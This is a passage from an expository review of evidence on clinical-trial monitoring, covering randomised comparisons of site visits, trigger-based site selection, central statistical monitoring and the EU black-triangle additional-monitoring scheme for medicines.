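| Central and local checks, with or without annual visits | Moderate | Very low |
| Targeted or remote verification, or full verification on site | Low | Very low |
| Visits prompted by triggers, or regular visits | Low | No data |

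Another study in the review tested whether centres need a visit before they start. In an international cancer trial, 135 French centres either received an opening visit automatically or had to ask for one. The centres with automatic visits recruited 302 patients and the others 271, a difference that chance could explain. The sponsor ended the comparison early because it wanted to send its monitors to centres with known problems instead.

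### Annual visits in the START trial

*A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020) tested what annual site visits add when other checks are already in place. The organisers of START, an international HIV trial about when to begin treatment, assigned 99 sites to a visit every year and 97 to no routine visits. Statisticians monitored all 196 sites centrally, and staff at each site checked their own work twice a year.

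Checks found serious violations in 134 of 2,107 participants (6.4%) at the visited sites and in 85 of 2,264 (3.8%) at the others, an odds ratio of 1.7 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.7). Because sites were assigned at random, both groups probably made similar mistakes and the visits helped monitors find more of them. START therefore measured detection, whereas in ADAMON and OPTIMON a higher number meant that more errors remained after monitoring. The START result suggests that central and local checks alone would have missed about two in five of the participants whose violations were found when visits were added. The true gap could be larger, because nobody audited the sites afterwards to see what the visits had missed.

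The largest difference was again in eligibility. Wyman Engen and colleagues report 12 ineligible participants at the visited sites and one at the others, an odds ratio of 12.2. The small numbers make this ratio very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.8 to 85.2. Participants were ineligible if, for example, they were pregnant or had already taken HIV drugs. Serious clinical events that sites had reported more than six months late were found in 34 participants at the visited sites and 19 at the others.

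The largest group of violations concerned consent, most often a missing signature page from the latest version of the form. When the coordinating centres followed up, they found nobody who had joined without proper consent. No one found altered or fabricated data.

The 469 visits cost just over $2 million, or about $4,300 each. This covered 16,599 hours of work and about $790,000 in international travel. If the visited sites would otherwise have had the same 3.8% detection rate as the other sites, the visits identified about 55 additional participants with violations, at roughly $37,000 each. Wyman Engen and colleagues concluded that the visits had been of limited value to START. That is a reasonable judgement for a large trial in which a dozen ineligible participants could hardly change the result. The same violations could matter much more in a trial with 60 participants, or in one where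 the treatment could seriously injure an ineligible person.

### Checking fewer data

A sponsor can also keep the visits and verify fewer data at each one. The most direct test, a French study called MONITORING, was not randomised. It processed the records of 126 patients from six trials twice, once after verifying all the data and once after verifying only the key data, such as consent, eligibility, the main outcome and serious adverse events. Compared with the fully verified version, the partly verified version had errors in 1.47% of all data and 0.78% of the key data. These figures may be slightly too low, because a monitor who noticed a mistake in the other data while checking the key data could correct it. The comparison also treated the fully verified version as free of errors.

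Targeted verification raised the total cost by €3,081 in this study. It cut the monitors' checking time from 317 hours to 140, but data managers then had to send the sites 587 additional questions about missing or inconsistent entries. At half an hour each, these took about 294 hours. Klatte suggests that inexperience with the method may explain part of the extra work. Still, a sponsor that counts only the hours its monitors save will overestimate the benefit, because some of the work moves to data managers.

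A small American pilot study randomised 32 patients to have their data verified either remotely, through access to their records, or on site as usual. The remote monitors could confirm more than 99% of the data, but they took longer over each form. The time comparison excluded travel by on-site monitors.

Evidence from after Cochrane's search is consistent with its findings on quality. *Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* (2023) describes a complete check of the data from four large trials after they had ended. The overall error rate was 0.40% under risk-based monitoring and 0.37% under conventional monitoring. For the data most important to judging whether the treatment worked, the rates were 0.15% and 0.28%. For the most important safety data, they were 0.49% and 0.67%, but that difference could be due to chance. This pattern is what one would hope for if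 monitors moved their attention from minor data to important data. But the two kinds of monitoring were used in different trials, which may also have differed in their staff, forms or procedures.

*Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* examined what changed when monitors went back over one trial's records for seven months. Staff were still entering and correcting data during that time, so some corrections attributed to the monitors might have happened anyway, which would make verification look more useful than it was.

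Most random data errors have little effect on a trial's conclusion because they occur about equally in both treatment groups. In one cancer trial discussed in Klatte's review, full verification revealed errors in the main outcome, but they did not differ systematically between the groups and barely changed the result. But a wrong dose or an overlooked allergy can injure a patient even if similar mistakes are equally common in both groups.

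### Where equal results can mislead

Researchers who compare a new drug with an established one in a non-inferiority trial usually know from earlier studies that the established drug works better than a placebo. Nobody had comparable evidence for intensive monitoring when ADAMON began, and ADAMON had no unmonitored group. Its result could therefore mean either that light monitoring prevents as many errors as intensive monitoring or that neither prevents many.

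Brosteanu and colleagues lean towards the second. If staff had learned from monitoring to avoid mistakes, patients who joined a site later should have had fewer major findings than those who joined earlier, but there was no such consistent trend. Monitoring did correct some errors. Auditors no longer found 298 of the 432 consent problems that monitors had recorded. In some trials, however, the organisers responded too weakly to their monitors' reports to solve systematic problems.

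ADAMON puts much of the blame on the trial protocols, which were often needlessly complicated, ambiguous or at odds with normal hospital practice. Intricate rules about which other medicines patients could take, for example, led to 89 findings, mostly in a single trial. Monitors can report breaches of these rules, but only the people who write the protocol can simplify it. ADAMON therefore gives a sponsor with money to spare a stronger reason to spend it on redesigning the trial than on either schedule of monitoring visits.

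The sites also knew that auditors would come, although they did not know which type of monitoring they were receiving. If expecting an audit made all the sites more careful, it could have narrowed the difference between the groups. A regulator that reduced monitoring without announcing audits might see a larger effect from the reduction.

These studies also did not test what happens when a sponsor puts its own trial in too low a class. The ADAMON team agreed on each trial's class with the researchers who ran it, after a structured risk analysis, and had no reason to prefer a low one. ADAMON admitted only non-commercial trials that already had written procedures and at least basic central monitoring. OPTIMON accepted only projects run by units with at least two years' experience of trials at several sites. Light monitoring may work less well for a sponsor that is inexperienced or has understated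 its trial's risks. Two other papers examined how well the sorting itself works. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) examined warning triggers, and *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* (von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues, 2017) examined a hospital's risk-based scheme.

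The evidence on lighter monitoring is weakest for the highest-risk trials, which ADAMON and OPTIMON both left out. ADAMON's risk-adapted plan for these trials (K1), which Klatte sets out, already called for more than six visits a year and for checking every patient's key data. Comparing it with intensive monitoring would have revealed little about the effect of checking less. OPTIMON's organisers likewise regarded full monitoring as appropriate for their highest tier, level D. Leaving these trials out was sensible, but it means that neither study supports lighter checks on the trials that could do the most harm.

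Both studies also counted breaches of the rules rather than injuries or wrong conclusions, and neither was large enough to provide much evidence about rare disasters. START's monitors found no fraud at the 99 sites they were assigned to visit, but if 3% of all such sites fabricated data, a random sample of 99 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.97^99 ≈ 0.05). This calculation also assumes that a monitor would recognise fabricated data on an annual visit.

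## Whether risk scores and warning triggers find the troubled trials and sites

ADAMON and OPTIMON compared different amounts of checking. A sponsor also has to decide which sites to check. Even if it can safely halve its visits, it may still send monitors to the wrong hospitals. If a risk score works, monitors should find more serious problems at high-scoring sites than at low-scoring ones. To test this, they have to visit low-scoring sites too.

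### Triggered and untriggered sites in TEMPER

Stenning and colleagues arranged such visits in a British study called TEMPER. It covered three large cancer trials, all in the middle class (Type B) of the 2011 British scheme. The tr
ial teams already used triggers to choose which hospitals to visit. *Implementing monitoring triggers and matching of triggered and control sites* (Diaz-Montana, Cragg and colleagues, 2019) describes the software used in the study. Most of the 38 triggers compared a proportion with a limit. One fired if more than 1% of a site's data fields were missing or under query. Others covered late forms, wrong doses, ineligible patients and unusually high or low numbers of serious adverse events. Staff could also record a "general concern" about a site. Each trigger that fired normally added one point to the site's score. Every few months the trial team reviewed the ranking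 and chose sites to visit, mostly from the top.

For each of 42 triggered sites, the software proposed an untriggered site in the same trial with a low score, a similar number of patients and a similar length of time in the trial. The average score was 4.0 at the triggered sites and 0.8 at the untriggered ones. Monitors visited both sites in a pair, usually within four weeks of each other, and planned the same checks at each. Nobody told the site staff about the study.

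The monitors graded a finding as critical if it could seriously affect patients' rights or safety or cast doubt on key data, and as major if the possible effect was smaller. Stenning and colleagues counted only findings that the trial's central office did not already know about. Triggers fire on problems the office can see, so TEMPER was a demanding test of whether the same sites also had problems the office could not see.

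| Findings counted | Triggered sites with at least one | Untriggered sites with at least one | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All major or critical | 37 of 42 (88.1%) | 34 of 42 (81.0%) | 7.1 (−8.3 to 22.5) |
| Without re-consent | 36 (85.7%) | 25 (59.5%) | 26.2 (8.0 to 44.4) |
| Without any consent findings | 29 (69.0%) | 19 (45.2%) | 23.8 (3.3 to 44.4) |
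| Critical only | 15 (36%) | 8 (19%) | 17 (−2 to 35) |

The team had expected serious findings at about 70% of triggered sites and had designed the study to detect a rate of 40% or less at the others, a gap of at least 30 points. The triggers failed on the prespecified main measure. Even the top of the confidence interval, 22.5 points, was below the 30-point gap.

The gap widened when the researchers left out re-consent, which means asking patients already in a trial to sign a new form after the trial information changes. Late or missing re-consent made up 162 of the study's 312 individual serious findings, and none of the triggers dealt with it directly. Among sites with serious findings, nine of the 34 untriggered sites had no other kind, compared with one of the 37 triggered sites, so leaving it out removed more untriggered sites from the count.

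A review committee that did not know which sites were triggered recommended the exclusion before the first analysis, so it was more than a search for a better result after the fact. The committee recommended it because most of the new forms described minor changes in side effects that a letter could have explained. Still, patients on treatment should hear about new side effects, and some heard late.

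If late re-consent is a serious failure, the triggers were little better than picking sites of similar size at random, and the sponsor needs to fix re-consent at every site. If it is mostly a paperwork problem, the triggers did pick out worse sites, but a low score was poor reassurance because 60% of the low-scoring sites had another serious problem.

Suppose a sponsor visits the 10 highest-scoring sites in a 100-site trial, and the rates without re-consent apply to all 100. The sponsor would find about nine troubled sites, compared with about six if it had chosen 10 at random. About 54 of the 90 unvisited sites would also be troubled. That number could be higher, because TEMPER's untriggered sites had especially low scores, and many of the unvisited sites would score between those sites and the 10 visited.

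The way the visits were run may have slightly favoured the triggers. More staff attended the triggered visits, staff knew which visits were triggered, and they checked a median of 44 consent forms at triggered sites compared with 35 at untriggered ones. But the extra forms cannot explain the wider gap, which remained when the team dropped all consent findings. Even among the "serious" findings, Stenning and colleagues saw nothing that threatened the results of any of the three trials.

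### What the triggers measured

Only three types of trigger were even modestly associated with serious findings: slow answers to data queries, protocol breaches, and the subjective "general concern". High recruitment and late forms, both common triggers in other trials, did not clearly predict anything.

Some triggers could hardly have separated good sites from bad. Diaz-Montana and colleagues report that one dosing trigger fired in 77% of assessments, while several others never fired. In *Monitoring metrics over time*, Yorke-Edwards, Diaz-Montana and colleagues (2022) found that two of the 17 triggers in one trial produced most of the total score. In another trial, scores varied so much over time that some untriggered sites later outscored the triggered sites they had been paired with, so which site got the visit depended partly on the date of the meeting.

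Scores fell after the visit at 22 of 35 triggered sites and at two of 34 untriggered ones. This difference doesn't prove that visits work, because if a team picks sites when their scores are unusually high, many of those scores will fall anyway, and a score of zero cannot fall.

For the most common problems, other remedies may work better than improving the triggers. In *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2020) reviewed all 312 serious findings and judged that 306 could in theory have been prevented or found without a visit. A log of re-consent dates at every site would have addressed 163 of them, with no need to rank the sites first. Cragg and colleagues call this a best case. They proposed the remedies themselves, and only 87 of the 450 people they asked to rate the remedies' feasibility replied.

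Unreported harm is harder to detect remotely. TEMPER's monitors found 25 serious adverse events or other notable events that sites had not reported. A site that leaves out such events can appear to have fewer problems in the database than one that reports them all. Searching national hospital records might reveal many of the missing events, but the people Cragg and colleagues consulted were unsure whether trial offices could do this in practice.

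### A high-risk class with fewer findings

TEMPER tested risk scores for sites within a trial, while von Niederhäusern and colleagues examined risk classes for whole studies. The trials unit at University Hospital Basel had used a version of ADAMON's scheme to classify 43 studies, rating 11 as low risk, 23 as medium risk and nine as high risk. Between 2012 and 2014, its monitors made 214 visits and recorded 2,961 findings.

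The high-risk studies tended to have fewer findings than the others. So did studies with an industry sponsor, an electronic database, experienced staff or vulnerable participants such as children. The researchers concluded that the risk scheme gave too little weight to the factors that most increased the number of findings. Under Basel's rules, inexperienced staff or the lack of an electronic database could lengthen a visit but did not lead to more visits.

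Some of the groups compared were small. Nine studies were high-risk, three were industry-sponsored, and only six of the 94 sites had inexperienced staff. Two observational studies had 413 and 710 findings, together 38% of the total. The researchers compared the groups using graphs, without statistical tests. They also could not calculate findings per patient, because monitors had not consistently recorded how many patients they checked. This matters because larger studies had more findings. For example, a study with one mistake for every ten of its 2,000 patients has 200 findings, while a study with one mistake for each of its 20 patients has only 20, even though its error rate is ten times as high.

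High-risk studies may also have been better run. Von Niederhäusern and colleagues suggest that closer regulation leads to better planning. If so, the high-risk classification could partly explain the low count of problems, and a sponsor that relaxed its checks because of that count might lose the benefit. Monitors also often left out problems that staff fixed during the visit, so the records of a site with capable staff could show fewer problems than the monitor found.

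The most important objection is that few of the findings the researchers counted concerned patient safety. About 46% were administrative, such as a missing CV, and 49% concerned patients' rights, such as a wrongly dated consent form. Only 32 findings, about 1%, concerned patient safety. ADAMON's classes, however, depend heavily on how much harm the treatment could do. For example, if a high-risk trial had 10 errors, each with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a serious injury, the expected number of injuries would be 0.1. If a low-risk trial had 50 errors, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, it would be 0.05. A simple count of errors would wrongly rank the low-risk trial as more dangerous.

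The Basel figures therefore support the criticism that a class based mainly on the treatment is a poor guide to how carefully a site works, but they do not show that the classes were wrong. TEMPER also supports this criticism. Sites where the research nurse handled more of the trial's tasks had fewer serious findings. Sites where the lead doctor handled more of them tended to have more serious findings, though this trend was weaker. A sponsor could use the danger of the treatment to decide how thorough its checks should be, and the competence of the staff to decide which sites need them most.

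In interviews, three Basel monitors said that the budget often limited their visits more than the risk class did, so even a perfect classification would not have helped much. Researchers in Basel have since designed a risk assessment that no longer sorts trials into low, medium and high. It lists a trial's particular weak points and tracks them on a dashboard, updated daily, showing, for example, overdue visits and serious adverse events (Klatte, 2023). Six users tested it, but nobody has yet shown that it makes trials safer.

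### Whether assessors choose the same tier

Even with a well-designed scale, assessors can rate the same trial differently. OPTIMON's organisers tested their four-level risk scale before using it, by giving 200 study protocols to 49 assessors. *Validation of a risk-assessment scale and a risk-adapted monitoring plan* reports a kappa of 0.48 for agreement between assessors, where zero is the agreement expected by chance and one is perfect agreement. In the simplest version of kappa, with four equally common levels, two assessors would choose the same level about 61% of the time (0.25 + 0.48 × 0.75).

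The intraclass correlation was 0.70, so roughly 70% of the variation in ratings came from real differences between protocols. The risk levels also matched the assessors' general impressions of risk, which they rated on a separate scale and which rose from an average of 0.6 at the lowest level to 7.9 at the highest. The risk levels therefore ordered studies sensibly on average, but a particular study could easily be placed one level too high or too low. Decision-makers accounted for more of the major disagreements than people who managed studies day to day, and badly written protocols caused most of the difficulties.

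American ethics boards have worked with vaguer categories. US rules define minimal risk as the risk people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. A board may not approve research on children that poses more than "a minor increase" over that level unless the children might benefit directly. For *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned the chairs of 188 boards and asked them to classify procedures on healthy 11-year-olds. The table leaves out chairs who answered "don't know".

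| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

Two randomly chosen chairs who classified the allergy test would agree about 36% of the time. If all the chairs had answered at random, the figure would be 33%. The drug study is more revealing because the question stated the risk. Shah and colleagues point out that a child faces about the same risk of death on a car trip across town at rush hour, yet 59% of the chairs put the study in the class that a board could not approve without a direct benefit. The chairs answered alone and by telephone, and full boards with complete protocols might agree more often.

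Real protocols have divided boards too. *An HIV Prevention Protocol Reviewed at 15 National Sites* describes a study that 11 ethics boards sent to full review, while four allowed a quicker review by one or a few members. In the ADAPTABLE trial, which compared two common doses of aspirin in 15,000 heart patients, some boards judged the risk more than minimal because patients could enroll without already taking aspirin. *Streamlining the institutional review board process in pragmatic randomized clinical trials* (Marquis-Gravel, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) reports that some sites then changed the entry criteria and others added a warning about bleeding. Approval took 31 to 474 days, although disagreement about risk was only one of several causes of delay.

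Some of this variation is deliberate. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* explains that the US rules left each board to decide what level of risk was acceptable. But where honest assessors disagree this much, a sponsor that chooses its own tier or assessor can often get a lighter tier without saying anything false.

### Searching the pooled data for unusual sites

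Triggers are designed to catch problems that someone anticipated. Central statistical monitoring, a more elaborate form of central monitoring, compares every site with all the others to find anything unusual. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 papers on the methods.

The analyst first runs many tests on each site's data. For example, they check whether the site's blood pressures have a different average from those elsewhere or vary too little, whether repeated measurements on the same patient are too similar, and whether too many readings end in zero. Invented numbers often fail such tests because people find it hard to imitate natural variation. Other tests are for unusual combinations of values. A height of 150 cm and a weight of 95 kg may each be common in a trial, but a site where many patients have both would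 stand out.

Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the site were no different from the rest. With 100 tests, an ordinary site would fall below 0.05 about five times by chance, so analysts need a way to combine the results. One method takes a weighted geometric mean of the p-values, with weights that reflect how the tests are correlated:

score = exp[(w₁ log p₁ + … + wₙ log pₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)]

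With equal weights, a site with p-values of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.002 gets a score of about 0.02, while a site with p-values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 gets about 0.49. The first site would go near the top of the list for investigation. The full calculation is more complicated but follows the same principle.

Finally, someone who knows the trial has to find out why the site is unusual. The site may have invented patients, but it may also have a badly calibrated scale or treat older people. Real data can also fail a test based on Benford's law, under which about 30% of numbers in many kinds of data begin with 1. Almost all adult systolic blood pressures begin with 1, for example, so Fronc and colleagues, who mention the test, go too far when they write that a departure from the law implies fraud.

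The review covers a range of methods but has limited evidence on their accuracy. In six of its studies, researchers knew which cases were fraudulent, so they could measure how many a method caught and how often it raised a false alarm. Three of these studies used unaltered data from real trials, and three used data that someone had modified. The real cases include only fraud that somebody discovered, and the subtlety of planted errors depends on who planted them. Fronc and colleagues judge that the established methods perform satisfactorily, but they do not report or compare the detection rates. Their statement that central statistical monitoring is "the most efficient way" to protect patients and data therefore goes well beyond the evidence they present.

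False alarms matter because fraud is probably rare. Suppose two of 200 sites invent data, and a method catches 90% of such sites while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones. It would flag about 12 sites, and only about two of them would have invented data. Investigators could use the list to choose sites for a closer look, but being on it would be weak grounds for accusing a site of fraud. One team in the review, which flagged individual patients, chose to investigate between 5% and 22.5% of them.

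Comparing sites also cannot reveal a mistake they all make. If a confusing protocol leads every hospital to measure the main outcome wrongly, no hospital stands out. Eligibility errors are also hard to find this way, as the site visits in START showed.

Bhattacharjee and Mukherjee (2026), in *Quantifying Eligibility Pattern Shifts*, propose a way to flag sites that may be enrolling ineligible patients. If a trial requires kidney function above 60 mL per minute, their method measures how many of a site's patients fall just above that limit and how much its patients differ from those in the rest of the trial. A doctor under pressure to recruit who records 58 as 61 would add to a suspicious cluster, but one who records it as 75 would not. They tested the method with simulations and a worked case study, which cannot show how often it would catch real ineligible patients. Because a hospital that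 treats sicker people would also have many borderline cases, they advise acting only when a second sign, such as a rise in protocol breaches, supports the first. This should reduce false alarms, but a site that enrols ineligible patients would escape action if the rest of its paperwork was in order.

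## What drug-safety databases show about closer monitoring of selected medicines

A trial sponsor can send a monitor to a hospital it is concerned about. For a medicine already on sale, closer monitoring often means asking doctors, pharmacists and patients to report more side effects, as the EU does through its additional monitoring scheme. These reports go into one database, EMA's EudraVigilance, so researchers can test whether the request increases reporting.

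### Which medicines carry the black triangle

The EU's additional monitoring scheme is for medicines whose risks are still poorly known. Under a 2010 law, EMA lists every medicine with an active substance that was not in any medicine authorised in the EU on 1 January 2011, and every biological medicine authorised after that date. A 2012 amendment added medicines approved conditionally or under exceptional circumstances, and those whose manufacturers must carry out a safety study after approval or meet special requirements for recording side effects. EMA's *List of medicines under additional monitoring* still gives these criteria. Most of them can be checked against records, and manufacturers do not choose the tier, so they have little room to game the scheme. Regulators may also propose other medicines, but none had done so by the end of 2016, according to the European Commission's *National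 and European Medicines Agency experience regarding the list of medicines* (2019).

The five-year limit applies only to medicines listed because they are new. In July 2026 EMA removed five medicines that had reached the limit, including the cancer drug Brukinsa. A medicine listed for another reason stays on the list until its manufacturer has met the conditions, which can take much longer. EMA's *List of medicinal products under additional monitoring* (2026) still includes Benlysta, which has been there since April 2013 because of a required study.

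The five-year limit is a simple form of re-tiering, but it is based on time rather than on how many people have taken the medicine. If 200 new patients a year take a drug for a rare disease, 1,000 will have taken it when the triangle comes off. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 would have had only about a 10% chance of appearing even once by then. With 200,000 new patients a year, it would have appeared about 100 times.

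### A list that grew twentyfold

EMA's first list, in April 2013, had 105 medicines. By December 2016 the list had grown to 2,099, and almost all of the growth came from products containing one of 13 old substances. Regulators had required studies of these substances after EU-wide safety reviews, and all 1,798 products containing them went on the list. If all the products with the same one of these substances are counted as one entry, the list had 314 entries, and the proportions listed for each reason are quite different.

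| | April 2013 | December 2016, every medicine | December 2016, each group counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 105 | 2,099 | 314 |
| New active substance | 70% | 9% | 63% |
| New biological medicine | 2% | 2% | 15% |
| Required safety study | 8% | 88% | 18% |
| Conditional approval or exceptional circumstances | 21% | 1% | 5% |

An analyst who studies side effects by substance would use the right-hand column, which shows that the upper tier tripled but still consisted mainly of new medicines. A pharmacist sees products, and most products with a triangle contained substances that had been in use for years, so the symbol became a poor sign that a medicine was new.

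EMA's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), also objected that the symbol is of little use for medicines with a required safety study. PRAC requires these studies when spontaneous reports cannot settle a question, and the symbol is meant to attract more spontaneous reports. The list also covers individual products, so if only one of two medicines with the same substance has a required study, only that one gets a triangle. Some national regulators had heard of patients who assumed the one without a triangle was safer. PRAC suggested listing whole substances or dropping required studies as a criterion. The European Commission decided in 2019 that the concerns did not call for an immediate change in the law.

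Readers also cannot tell from the triangle whether a biological medicine is entirely new or a new version of a familiar drug. The July 2026 list includes at least four recent versions of denosumab, a bone drug that doctors have prescribed for well over a decade. Monitoring them makes sense because copies of a biological medicine are never identical to the original.

Listing a medicine for "additional monitoring" also changes regulators' work less than the name suggests. In 60% of member states, regulators did not separately identify reports about listed medicines. Twenty of 26 national regulators said the scheme had added to their work, but their estimates of the addition ranged from 0.02 to 1 full-time posts.

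### Whether the triangle brings in more reports

In *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020) compared the number of reports in the 12 months before and after a medicine joined the list. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before a change and tests whether the later months depart from it. Reports could jump at once or start to follow a steeper trend, and the researchers expected a jump. They adjusted for the season and for the estimated number of patients taking the medicine, so that growing sales would not look like better reporting.

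None of the 11 substances studied showed a statistically significant jump in reports. Five were on the list as new medicines, and reports rose gradually for two of these. The monthly trend steepened by 10% (95% confidence interval 3% to 18%) for the hepatitis C drug boceprevir and by 13% (4% to 22%) for Xgeva, a denosumab product for cancer patients. The other six were on the list because of a required study. Reports rose for none of these six, and fell by 5% a month for natalizumab and rivaroxaban and by 16% a month for varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking.

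Xgeva offers the best evidence that the triangle can work. Its reports rose, while those for Prolia, another denosumab product that treats osteoporosis and had no triangle, stayed flat. But the two products go to very different patients, and the rise is suspiciously large for a symbol on a leaflet to have caused. Segec and colleagues call the increases modest, but 13% a month compounds to more than a fourfold rise in a year. Even after the small initial dip in their model, Xgeva would have ended the year with about three times as many reports as the old trend implied. The researchers did not collect information on events such as press coverage or warning letters to doctors, which could also have prompted reports.

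The falls in reporting are equally weak evidence that the triangle does harm. Regulators often require a study after publicity about a safety scare has pushed reports up, and reports then decline as attention fades. TEMPER's site scores had the same problem.

The lack of an immediate jump is also weaker evidence than it seems. For each of the 11 substances, the confidence interval included an immediate rise of at least 40%, and for one it included a rise of 250%. The study could easily have missed a 25% increase, which would have been useful to regulators. An immediate jump was perhaps unlikely anyway, because nobody relabels packs that have already left the factory.

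The largest gap in the study by Segec and colleagues is that it covers few of the medicines for which the EU designed the scheme. They included only medicines with a year of sales before listing and at least 10 reports a month. Of 79 substances with enough history, 68 had too few reports. Many other new medicines had carried the triangle from their first day on sale, so they had no earlier period for comparison.

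EMA and the national regulators told the Commission that even a larger and longer study would be unlikely to prove an effect. That may be too pessimistic. Segec and colleagues suggest introducing such a measure in different regions at different times, or checking whether reports fall when a medicine loses its triangle. The second needs no policy change, since medicines regularly reach the five-year limit.

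### Who notices the symbol

*What are the patients' and health care professionals' understanding and behaviors* (Januskiene, Segec and colleagues, 2020) describes an online survey about the triangle that EMA ran in autumn 2017. Of 2,918 respondents, 51% had seen the symbol before; the share was highest among pharmacists (83%) and lowest among patients (30%). When asked to explain it in their own words, 36% gave a correct answer and 20% a wrong one. Many of the wrong answers described the medicine as toxic or untested.

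One national regulator told EMA that some patients might be avoiding medicines with the triangle. If so, these patients are misreading a request to watch for side effects as a warning against the treatment, and those who go without an effective drug may be worse off.

About 88% of respondents said they would probably or definitely report a side effect of a medicine with the triangle, and the same share said so for new medicines in general. The symbol may therefore add little for people who already know that a drug is new. Past reporting also suggests a small effect. Of the 1,668 people who had ever reported a side effect, 227 had done so for a medicine with a triangle, and 37% of those 227 said the symbol had influenced them, which is about 84 people, or 5% of everyone who had made a report.

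Even these figures probably make the scheme look better than it is. EMA and organisations of patients and health professionals publicised the survey, so it mostly reached people with an interest in medicines. Nearly half of the answers came from Portugal, Germany and Italy.

### Where safety signals arise

Collecting more reports is meant to help find safety signals sooner. PRAC assessed 269 signals between April 2013 and December 2016. Of these, 58 (21%) concerned only medicines on the list, 26 concerned both listed and unlisted medicines, and 185 (69%) concerned only unlisted medicines.

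Signals about listed medicines were not clearly more serious than those about unlisted medicines. Four of the 58 signals about listed medicines led to a full safety review, compared with two about unlisted medicines. Product information was updated less often for listed medicines, at 38% compared with 49%. There were only six full reviews in total, so EMA reasonably concluded that the outcomes were similar.

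*Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* (Montané and Santesmases, 2023) examined 92 alerts from 2013 to 2019, which concerned 84 drugs. Of these drugs, 22 (26%) were under additional monitoring. Such drugs featured in 42.5% of the alerts that came from the Spanish agency and 17.3% of those that came from the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

### Why these shares need a denominator

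We need to know what share of all medicines was on the list before we can call the 21% a failure because four-fifths of signals did not come from the list alone, or Spain's 26% a success because new drugs appear so often.

According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the public version of the database covered 4,525 active substances at the end of 2025. If the total was similar in 2016, the list's 314 entries made up about 7% of it and accounted for 21% of the signals. That is about 18 signals per 100 entries on the list, compared with about four per 100 substances off it. The comparison is crude because some entries share a substance and the list was much shorter for most of the period. Counting products instead would make the difference look far larger, because the list's 2,099 medicines are only about 0.15% of the 1.43 million product entries that companies have submitted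 to EMA.

The choice also changes how worthwhile it seems to monitor medicines listed because of required studies. These medicines accounted for 19% of the 58 signals. They made up 88% of the products on the list, so by that count monitoring them looks like a waste of attention. When each group counts once, they made up only 18% of the entries and look about average.

The most useful denominator would be the number of patients treated. If listed medicines accounted for 2% of all treatment, a 21% share of signals would mean they had roughly 13 times as many signals per patient as other medicines. If they accounted for 40%, they would have fewer than half as many.

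Even a good denominator would only show whether the EU lists the medicines about which there is most to learn. It would not show whether the triangle helped anyone learn it, because unexpected safety problems can emerge with or without a symbol on a new drug's leaflet. A safety problem can also be the reason a medicine is listed, since it can lead PRAC to require a study, which then puts the medicine on the list.

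The 185 signals from outside the list show that regulators were right not to ignore the lower tier. In 2025 EMA's systems produced 14,555 statistical screening reports on 2,799 substances, covering each substance every one, three or six months. Screening the lower tier this way takes few resources and lets regulators discover harm from a medicine that had not been given a triangle. Of the 60 signals that PRAC assessed that year, 85% drew on EudraVigilance data.

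Manufacturers contributed much less through a pilot scheme in which they screened the database for selected substances. From February 2018 to the end of 2025, companies sent regulators 61 separate signal notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The EU ended the pilot in 2025. These figures exclude safety findings that companies report in other ways, but they give little reason to think companies would find most signals if regulators left the screening to them.

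### Side effects that nobody reports

All these counts depend on someone deciding to report a side effect. Januskiene and colleagues cite a review that put under-reporting as high as 94%. At that rate, regulators hear of six side effects in every 100, and doubling the number of reports would still leave 88 unreported. EudraVigilance received about 1.77 million reports in 2025, but that total is little help in estimating how many side effects went unreported.

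In the survey, 76% of health professionals who had seen a side effect had reported at least one. This seems more encouraging, but the figure would include a doctor who saw 50 side effects and reported only one.

Under-reporting harms signal detection less when it affects all types of reaction equally. Suppose liver injury makes up 3 of the 100 reports about a drug and 1% of reports about all other drugs. The ratio of these proportions is 3, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.0 to 9.1, so chance could explain it. If a triangle doubled reports of every kind, 6 of 200 reports would be of liver injury. The ratio would still be 3, but the interval would narrow to about 1.4 to 6.6, making the signal clearer. If the triangle instead added 100 reports of headaches and none of liver injury, the ratio would fall to 1.5 and the signal would be harder to detect.

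Reporting is uneven in practice. The most common reasons respondents gave for not reporting a side effect were that it was already known (35%), that it was not serious (18%), and that they were unsure whether the medicine had caused it (15%). The first two reasons do little harm to the search for new dangers. The third is more worrying, because it is most natural to doubt the cause when nobody has yet linked the medicine to the injury. Another 44 patients and members of the public wrote that a doctor had not believed them or had refused to report the side effect. Reports that do arrive may also be in the wrong category, which can delay their discovery.

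### How long harm takes to surface

American records show how often regulators learn something important about a drug after approving it. Under accelerated approval, FDA allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market based on an indirect measure of benefit, such as tumour shrinkage, and requires the manufacturer to confirm the benefit later. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) followed the 52 new cancer drugs that FDA approved this way between 2011 and 2020.

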